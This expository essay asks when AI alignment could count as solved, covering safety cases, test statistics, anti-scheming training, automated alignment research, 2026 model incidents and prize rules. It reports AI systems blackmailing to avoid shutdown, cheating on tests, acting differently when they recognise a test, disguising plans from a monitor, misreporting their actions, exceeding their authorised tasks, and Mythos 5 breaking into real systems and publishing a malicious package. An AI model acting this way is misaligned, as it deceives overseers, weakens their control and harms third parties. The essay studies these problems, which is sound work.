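Instead of waiting for the breaker to run out of ideas, a developer could try to prove that the system is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call for AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark are among the co-authors. Producing the guarantee takes three components:

- A **safety specification** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
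- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **verifier** provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model says.

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the specification might be that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar in any week stays below one in a million. The world model would be a set of equations for how the patient's body responds to insulin, food and exercise. A proof would cover every combination of meals and exercise that the equations allow, including those nobody has tested. But if the patient starts taking a drug that the equations leave out, the pump may cause harm even though the proof is correct.

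Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. This seems achievable for a pump, but the model for a superintelligent system that talks to people, writes software and designs machines would have to include much of society. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept guarantees weaker than a full proof, such as a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. They concede that terms like "harm" are hard to define formally.

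Their main argument is that tests alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, although engineers could also learn from the many collapses. The bridge example also suggests that people can regard an engineering problem as more or less solved when the failure rate is low but above zero.

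A British government funding body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has funded this approach since 2024, at first under Dalrymple. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". It now concentrates on tools for proving things about software, hardware and infrastructure, which is a much smaller problem than guaranteeing the behaviour of a general AI system. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the focus changed because AI was advancing so fast that many of the capabilities the programme had planned to develop would probably arrive anyway. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

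Ammann also explains what still has to be trusted when computers do the proving. People no longer need to check every step, but they have to examine the specification and the assumptions carefully, because checking the proof won't reveal mistakes in them. Those who didn't produce the proof also need good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them. Even a perfect proof settles little in practice if no regulator will act on it.

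### A bounded probability of harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from industries where accidents can kill people, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how it should apply to the most advanced AI. The developer has to show that the risk is acceptably low in a particular setting, not that harm is impossible.

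*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example argument about a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. It also lists "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undo a claim if true. At this stage, the argument supports a decision to fund more work. It indicates that RobotCorp could later argue that the agent is safe to deploy, once the company has put certain controls in place and the evidence has met its objectives.

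This claim is much more precise than "solved" because it specifies one agent, one company, one period and one probability. Even if it is true of each company, the combined risk can still be high. If 1,000 companies each ran an agent exactly at that limit, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one unacceptable harm within a year would be 1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 33%.

A developer can try to reach a low failure rate by combining safeguards. Suppose each of two monitors misses 1 lie in 100. If their misses are independent, only 1 lie in 10,000 gets past both. But if the developer trained both monitors on the same data, they may miss the same lies, and as many as 1 in 100 could get past both. The safety case therefore depends mostly on the evidence that the misses are independent, which a reader can't tell from the final number alone.

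Developers can also choose what kind of argument to make. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes arguments that the risk is below a threshold, that the system is no worse than something else, and that the developer followed a recognised framework. The retrained coding assistant might lie no more often than human contractors, who sometimes claim to have run checks they skipped, and still exceed a threshold of one lie in a million. Evidence that the developer followed a framework shows even less about safety without separate evidence that the framework keeps risk low.

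Safety cases are hardest to make for the systems that worry people most. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a project to build AGI should stop at a checkpoint if it can't make its safety case. But it also says that full safety cases aren't yet possible for models significantly more advanced than today's, and that it may become possible to train such a model before anyone can produce a watertight case for it. Ball raised the same difficulty about the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

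### Solving, handling and avoiding

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from the outcome people want instead of the evidence they need. Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, sets two goals. One is safety, by which he means only that AI systems don't seize so much power, in ways neither their users nor their designers intended, that they become the dominant actors on the planet. The other is access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. Aiming for the benefits can lead to failure on safety, and he calls this the core of the alignment problem. He then distinguishes four outcomes:

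| Outcome | Do AI systems take control? | Have people built superintelligent agents? | Can people safely use the agents' main beneficial abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | Yes | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |
| Avoiding | No | No | There are none to use |
| Handling | No | Yes | No, perhaps only for a few tasks such as mathematics |
| Solving | No | Yes | Yes, and people have access to the main benefits |

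Someone who avoids or merely handles the problem can still get the benefits in other ways, such as from AI systems with narrower abilities or from enhanced human thinking. If they don't get the benefits, Carlsmith calls the result "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary. The ban proposed in the *Statement on Superintelligence* would avoid the problem until somebody could solve it.

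His definition of solving is deliberately modest. He leaves out five more demanding standards:

- **Safety at all scales:** people could safely go on to build the most powerful AI possible.
- **Fully competitive safety:** they could do so as fast as the most reckless developer.
- **Permanent safety:** AI never takes control at any later time.
- **Near-term safety:** AI doesn't take control in, say, the first few decades after superintelligence arrives.
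- **Complete alignment:** the AI fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection.

One company could therefore solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense while a rival's out-of-control AI was about to take over. Misuse doesn't count against a solution either, so the problem could be solved for a superintelligence that a dictator controls. Carlsmith acknowledges that solving the problem isn't enough on its own. He cares most about getting safe, superintelligent help with the remaining problems, including meeting the more demanding standards.

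This settles most of the five parameters. The problem is loss of control, the system is an AI just capable enough to count as superintelligent, the burden of safety measures must be low enough that competition doesn't lead to disaster before anyone builds such a system safely, and one careful developer is enough. Carlsmith doesn't set a standard of assurance, though. A company that built a superintelligent agent with a 30% chance of catastrophe, and avoided one by luck, might count as having solved the problem, unless being "able" to use the agent safely requires more than luck. The definition is useful for choosing a goal, but an official deciding beforehand whether to permit the attempt would also need to know how confident to be that it would be safe.

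### Leike and Hubinger on the present evidence

Leike and his Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger published seemingly opposing conclusions about alignment within about two months of each other. Leike's essay is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) says he is very worried about future systems.

Leike's optimism comes from what happened during 2025. Several companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and some early models trained this way cheated on tests or lied. Most would also blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic measures such behaviour by having one AI model put another into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, while a third judges the result. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. By this measure, Anthropic's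 models improved a great deal between May and November.

Leike's best example is agentic misalignment, in which a model acts against the people it works for, as in the blackmail cases. Anthropic added some training data and prompts aimed at the problem, and he writes that the behaviour "went to essentially 0" from its Sonnet 4.5 model onwards. This is a real counterpart to the fix for the coding assistant, with similar limits: it concerns one kind of misbehaviour, in one company's models, as measured by tests. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, but Leike thinks this had only a minor effect. When Anthropic removed a dataset that made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the finished model was less suspicious and better behaved.

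He doesn't claim that this solves alignment. He calls today's work alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what current models do. He considers controlling models whose actions people can't understand an unsolved problem.

Hubinger agrees with nearly all of this. He thinks current models are pretty well aligned, and that developers can probably handle misbehaviour that is easy to detect. But he thinks the evidence so far says little about the hard cases. In early 2024 he listed three ways in which a model could acquire bad goals, with his estimate of the chance that each would be catastrophic:

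| How the model might acquire bad goals | Estimate in early 2024 | His view in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From learning to predict text, before any other training | 5–10% | Down to 1–5% |
| From further training that brings out a harmful character | 10–15% | Seen so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
| From training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, which rewards gaining money and influence | 20–25% | The most worrying, and hardly encountered yet |

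So the reassuring evidence is mostly about the route he had worried about least. He adds that supervising systems more capable than their supervisors is a separate difficulty, and he thinks developers haven't really encountered it yet either.

Leike and Hubinger seem to agree on what "solved" means, since both deny that alignment is solved and both regard supervising superhuman systems as the hard part. They also mostly agree about today's models.

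Leike and Hubinger differ in what they expect next. Leike thinks developers only need an AI system that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, so they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. He thinks people could check the system's work because it would be working in their own field. Hubinger also wants AI to do this research, but he thinks that aligning such a system may require solving some of the hard problems, and that a race between companies may leave too little time. A reader who commented on Leike's essay worries that if closely related models do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistakes, with nobody independent to catch them.

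This is a factual disagreement about systems that don't exist yet, and it may be smaller than it sounds. If Hubinger's three routes were independent, his 2024 estimates would give a 32–43% chance that at least one proved catastrophic. Someone with that view could honestly say that the problem is hard or that it looks solvable. Ryan Greenblatt, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Some people would call that solvable, but no aviation regulator would accept a 7% risk of catastrophe. Asking Leike and Hubinger how likely a specific result is by a specific date would reveal more than comparing the words they use to describe the problem.

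Researchers might get evidence about which view is right by training a model on long business tasks until it starts to seek power and hide that it is doing so, then testing whether simple training data removes the behaviour. Hubinger wants to study this problem in models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, because the researchers then know what to look for. Removing the behaviour would support Leike's view, though a fault that researchers planted may be easier to remove than one that develops unnoticed. Both men wrote before AI models escaped from test environments in 2026, so their assessments of the evidence may have changed.

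### Solved, or only maintained

Some people would object that "solved" is the wrong word for any kind of safety. Airlines inspect aircraft, replace parts and investigate accidents for as long as the aircraft fly. Software companies keep issuing security updates because attackers keep finding new weaknesses. On this view, the standard for AI should be good ongoing management. A company with a deceptive coding assistant should keep checking a sample of the assistant's reports, fix new kinds of lies as they appear, and be able to withdraw the assistant quickly.

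AI safety is likely to need such maintenance because a safety result holds under certain conditions, and the use of AI changes those conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the old record no longer shows that the car is safe. RobotCorp's claim covers only three months, so the company would have to argue it again each quarter. Carlsmith also rejects permanent safety as a goal, partly because he thinks seeking it means trying to control the future too much.

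But maintenance works only if people notice failures and survive them. Commenters on the Alignment Forum copy of Hubinger's post disagreed about this. One argued that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it, as engineers do when a bridge falls. The commenter added that each well-behaved model can help supervise the next, which will be only slightly more capable.

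Hubinger replied that a misaligned model might not cause a visible disaster like a collapsed bridge. Developers will probably use it to help design its successor, and it could secretly give the successor its own goals. The failure would then pass from one generation to the next. He also expects the gap in ability between successive models to grow. Another commenter disputed this, arguing that it depends on how ability is measured. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, while scores on a general index of their abilities have risen at a steady rate.

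Hubinger's point about sabotage is a serious problem for the maintenance view. Aviation can rely on repair because a crash leaves wreckage for investigators, and the faulty aircraft doesn't usually interfere with the design of the next one. Maintenance would be possible for AI only after someone had adequately solved at least one problem, how to detect a model that is hiding its goals.

The other reply to the objection is that some component problems can be solved completely, even if safety as a whole can't. For example, a common programming mistake used to let programs write past the end of their allotted memory, which attackers could exploit. Some programming languages now check every memory access automatically. Ordinary programs written in them don't have this flaw, though attackers have moved on to other methods.

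ARIA's current work aims at end points of this kind. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a firewall, the software that controls which network traffic may enter a system, with a proof that it behaves as specified. An American defence research programme had already shown that such proofs can make software meaningfully more secure. A proof that a particular program never lets a forbidden message through stays valid however much the program is used, but it stops applying if someone changes the program. It also doesn't prevent an employee from giving away a password.

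These problems have end points because someone can define success exactly, and later events can't easily change whether the program meets that definition. ARC's diamond problem might be similar if anyone found a method that worked in every case. The claim "superintelligence is safe" is different because it depends on what people ask the system to do, who controls it and how the rest of the world responds. A government that permanently lifted a ban because experts agreed on that claim in a particular year would be treating safety as proven, when it has to be maintained.

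## What tests can and cannot show about a claimed solution

When a developer claims to have fixed a safety problem, the evidence is usually a test score. Researchers get from the problem to the score roughly like this:

1. They pick a behaviour that stands for the problem. For deception, it might be telling a user something the model has good evidence is false.
2. They write situations in which the model could behave that way, and choose a rule or another AI model to grade the responses.
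3. They measure how often the model misbehaves.
4. They change the training, measure again, and call the problem fixed if the score is good enough.

The company with the deceptive coding assistant did all this before it announced its solution. It found no lies in 1,000 tasks, but the assistant could still be deceptive even if that count is correct.

A test may measure only part of the problem. If the grader looks only for false statements, an assistant can describe every check that passed, leave out the one that failed, and still get full marks.

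Training may also fit the assistant to the test. If the engineers' training examples resemble the test tasks, the assistant may learn to report honestly only on tasks of that kind. Some of this fitting can happen even if the engineers never train on the tests. If they try forty fixes and keep the one with the highest score, that fix probably scored highest partly by luck.

The assistant may recognise the test, as Volkswagen's engine software recognised emissions tests, and be honest only during the test. Or the fix may work on this assistant but not on its successor, which has different weights and perhaps new abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations including that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

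### The rule of three

Suppose that none of this goes wrong, and a model gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. If each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

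| Clean trials | 95% upper bound per trial | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but a clean record of that length can't show it. The coding assistant's 1,000 clean tasks support a claim that it lies in fewer than 1 task in 100. To support a limit of 1 in a million, the company would need about three million clean tasks.

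Trials are often less independent than they look. If a team makes 10,000 trials by rewording 100 situations, and the model treats every version of a situation alike, the team effectively has 100 trials and the bound is 3%. Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test, an automated behavioural audit, has roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). Even if all the scenarios were independent and a model did nothing dangerous in any of them, the bound would be 0.15%, or about 1 in 670.

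The bound also holds only if real uses resemble the trials. Suppose that 1 real use in 1,000 is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails in half of those. It then fails in 0.05% of all uses, or 50,000 times in 100 million, which is above the bound from 10,000 trials without a failure. The testers could run a billion more trials of the same kind without finding the fault.

In 2026, Anthropic's models took part in security exercises that required them to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured, and in four incidents a model broke into real systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, involving six runs. That is about 1 run in 23,500, so a tester who read 10,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 65% chance of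 finding none of the six.

Yet when Anthropic recreated some of the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The behaviour was rare overall because the circumstances were rare. Anthropic had never run a test exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, and it admits that its pre-release testing "did not warn us".

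Adversaries make the bound even less reliable because they deliberately look for failures. If each attempt to make a model misbehave has an independent 0.03% chance of working, a program that makes 10,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then repeat whatever worked and share it. This calculation understates the risk, since a skilled attacker also learns from failed attempts.

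### Anti-scheming training

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, to train models not to scheme. Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. It is hard to observe directly, so the researchers measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test.

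"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" describes training OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written principles against covert action and deception before acting. The models were then tested on 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, that differed greatly from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

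A thirtyfold fall in unfamiliar situations is good evidence that the models learned more than how to handle the training examples. But the remaining rate of 0.4% is still 1 run in 250. The researchers also tried the method on a model they had first trained to pursue a hidden goal. The method mostly worked, but they still found misbehaviour when they searched harder.

The researchers also found that the models' written reasoning often included references to the possibility of being tested, and more often after the training. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

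Suppose a model never acts covertly when it suspects a test, but acts covertly 13% of the time when it doesn't. For test awareness alone to bring the rate down to 0.4%, the model would have to suspect a test in about 97% of runs. That seems too high for awareness to be the whole explanation, but a model can also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so nobody can say how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

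In Anthropic's incidents, a model seems to have behaved worse because it thought it was being tested. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic later replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

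Anthropic then tested two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of that incident. The models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because that was true, the result doesn't show what they would have done on the real internet.

Reading the model's reasoning to settle this can also mislead. In July 2026 Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models kept writing that the targets were part of the simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. One kind of monitor Anthropic has since tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

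### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for fixes to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Most of the models the agents tried to improve were much smaller than commercial ones. For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time, and used the scores to choose what to try next.

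The researchers defined success as the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that a method closed:

Share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five public tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps closed. If a method raises one score from 40% to 85% and another from 60% to 64%, it closes 75% of the first score's gap to 100% and 10% of the second's. The ordinary mean of these shares is 42.5%, but the geometric mean is √(0.75 × 0.10), or about 27%. A method that fails to improve one of the scores gets zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by doing very well on an easy test and ignoring the rest.

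The researchers also held back one test for each kind of misbehaviour. The agents did not know about these tests, and the operating system blocked their access to the data. In all ten cases, the agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden test. The researchers then tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and also tested methods with Petri, an auditing tool that uses simulated conversations to try to elicit bad behaviour. The gains persisted on the larger models, and almost every Petri comparison showed improvement.

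This is strong evidence that the methods did more than fit the measure. The precautions mattered, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised a single test.

Still, the researchers claim that the agents "mitigate" the failures, which is much weaker than claiming that they solve them. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. If a model misbehaves in half the trials of a test, closing 26% of the gap leaves it misbehaving in 37% of them, and closing 96% leaves it misbehaving in 2%. The rule of three, by contrast, applies to a model that hasn't failed in any trial.

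Chen and colleagues also checked for lost ability in only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. They rejected a method only if the whole confidence interval for one of these scores was below the original model's, so a small loss could go unnoticed. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Developers would need to know this before relying on the methods, especially since Hubinger worries most about training on long, real-world tasks.

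The researchers found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan from the monitor that had to approve it. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The researchers caught them with another AI model that read the agents' reasoning. Anthropic says such attempts still tend to appear there, but an agent that cheated more carefully might leave no sign of it in its reasoning.

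In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the 65% comes from Petri audits, the same measure Sonnet 5 was optimising. It is therefore weaker evidence of general improvement than the results on hidden tests in the main study.

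Chen and colleagues chose these ten failures partly because researchers can already measure them. Many experts consider the hard part to be eliciting latent knowledge and supervising systems more capable than people. These problems have no comparable tests, so an agent has no reliable score to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research on such problems could look convincing and contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developers would then believe they had aligned the next model when they had not.

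### Defences against adversarial images

Image recognition researchers have already been through a long series of claimed solutions. In the early 2010s they discovered that tiny changes to an image, often too small for a person to see, could make a program mistake a panda for a gibbon. Many teams published defences. They usually tested a defence against known attacks and reported that it worked.

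*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on an effect that made the standard attacks fail without making the program much safer. Attacks designed for those seven defeated six completely and the other partly.

Reviewers then came to expect stricter tests using "adaptive" attacks, which researchers design with full knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still defeated thirteen more defences, although the inventors had tried to carry out adaptive tests themselves. The researchers picked the thirteen as instructive cases rather than at random, but the result suggests that inventors often don't attack their own work as hard as outsiders do, even when they know they should.

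Researchers have since agreed on a standard set of automated attacks as a minimum test, and they publicly rank the defences that withstand it. Others work on defences with a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the program's answer. These proofs are valuable, but they don't cover other kinds of change that an attacker could make.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences meant to stop users or hidden instructions from making a language model misbehave. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but the paper's new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

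Defences were in some ways easy to test in image recognition. Everyone could see whether the program had named the right animal, and because many teams released their code, outsiders could attack the defences as often as they liked. Outsiders usually can't do this with the most capable language models, because the companies keep the weights private. It is also usually harder to tell whether a model has deceived someone than whether it has misidentified an animal.

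### The developers' verdicts in 2026

Anthropic revised its assessment of alignment risk during the summer of 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, said that the company had assessed the alignment risk from its most capable generally available model as very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed the first three security incidents. By 1 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and explained that the incidents had made the company less certain.

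Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's behavioural audit. Anthropic has also broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. But the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low. This seems right, because earlier testing had missed the incidents, and a better audit score is only modest evidence that the testing now misses nothing else. The overall score also obscures some less reassuring results. When tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared it with.

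The rating is based on an argument as well as on scores. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Readers can therefore dispute specific claims. But Anthropic attaches no probability to "low" or "very low" in the system card passages that give the ratings, so it is hard to tell how much the rating changed in September or what evidence would change it again.

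On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that Astra had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks.

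The tests showed that OpenAI's model sometimes misreports its actions. That is easier than showing that a model never does, because a few clear cases are enough to establish the problem, while even a great many honest reports can't rule it out. If OpenAI retrains the model and it passes the same tests, the company will still have to ask whether the model has only learned to pass those particular tests.

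On the same day, OpenAI proposed a stricter procedure for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal extends safety cases to training, where accidents can happen before a model has any users.

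卜 gives more details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone outside the training team writes a "dissent report", looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, which the anti-scheming study suggests is necessary.

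The dissent report is perhaps the best of these ideas because the history of image defences suggests that people are poor at attacking their own work. But a writer from the same company may share the team's assumptions and its interest in finishing the model.

### Who sets the bar and who can check it

At both companies, the developer chooses the tests, decides what score is good enough and applies the result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders get it. The advisory group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement doesn't seem automatic.

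OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a major product, because of its own tests, which suggests that such arrangements can work. But a company that sets a demanding standard can later relax it when a rival is about to pull ahead, and outsiders might not find out if the standard was never published as a number.

Two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's security incidents. Anthropic has given it access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. This is far more access than most researchers get, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily. METR's November report on the company's pace of research shows how little of the evidence may reach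 everyone else.

According to 卜, OpenAI's proposal for safety cases would give auditors enough access to verify the argument. Auditors could then ask for the failed runs as well as the successful ones, and find out how many fixes the engineers tried before one passed. They could also write their own tests and keep them secret from the developer, as Chen and colleagues did with their agents. The company wouldn't have to publish the weights, but it would have to let someone else try to prove it wrong.

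OpenAI has asked for some of these duties to become law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that the company wants to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. If Congress agrees, it will have to decide whether a developer may meet them with its own tests.

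## Rules for declaring a problem solved

Mathematicians can state a problem exactly and prove the answer, yet they still need a rule for deciding when someone has solved it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. Its rules set three conditions:

1. The solution has appeared in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or in another form that the institute's scientific advisory board accepts.
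2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.

The board decides whether a claim meets these conditions, and it can ask specialists to examine the proof. The rules do not set a percentage for general acceptance.

Journal publication alone would have been a poor test of whether the Poincaré conjecture, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, had been solved. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. The papers were terse, so several teams spent about three years writing out the argument in full, and they found no serious gap. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010.

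In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers that isn't one of the seven. A journal published it in 2021. By then the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had spent a week discussing the proof with him and concluded that a crucial step doesn't follow. Mochizuki says they misunderstood his theory. A small group accepts the proof, but most number theorists don't, so it would fail the last condition despite meeting the first two.

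A waiting period gives critics time to find mistakes, but two years may be too short. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a flaw in it.

In the newest case, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, on 8 September 2026, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). As many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it together. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop infinite speeds.

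The official problem statement allows a proof that a flow breaks down while an outside force pushes on the fluid, and OpenAI's claim concerns this version. Klainerman, a mathematician who works on such equations, calls the solution technically impressive but thinks it teaches us little about real fluids, because the flows are unphysical and probably very unstable. He would rather know whether flows stay smooth for all but an exceptional set of starting conditions, a question he considers far beyond both people and AI at present. OpenAI could win the prize without answering the question he considers more important. The same could happen with a safety problem if its official statement includes an easier option.

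The claim doesn't yet count as a solution under the institute's rules. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day of the announcement, the two-year waiting period wouldn't end until September 2028. The wait only helps if people read the proof during that time, but on 6 October OpenAI also released hundreds of other AI-generated manuscripts. Klainerman thinks many of the claimed results are correct, but objects that AI can write papers much faster than mathematicians can check them.

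Software can do some of the checking. A program called a proof assistant can verify every step of a proof once someone has written it in a formal language. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres. It depended on so much computation that the referees, after years of work, could say only that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales and a large team finished a formally checked version in 2014, which removed nearly all the remaining doubt.

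People still have to examine the statement whose proof the software has checked. Suppose a team wants to prove that no fluid of a certain type ever reaches infinite speed, but mistakenly defines the type so that no fluid belongs to it. The theorem is then trivially true, and the software will correctly accept it. The software also can't determine whether the forced Navier–Stokes problem was the right one to solve. For most safety problems this is the larger difficulty, because researchers haven't agreed on an exact statement.

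### A solution that has to convince people

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI said that achieving this goal included providing evidence and arguments that "convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem has been solved".

OpenAI's requirement that it convince the research community is close to the Clay Institute's condition of general acceptance. It is a good addition because it stops OpenAI from meeting the goal simply by believing that it has. But OpenAI didn't specify who belongs to the community or how many of them it has to convince, and machine-learning researchers and safety researchers might reach different conclusions. An organisation that has to convince people by a deadline also has a reason to work on being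 persuasive as well as being right.

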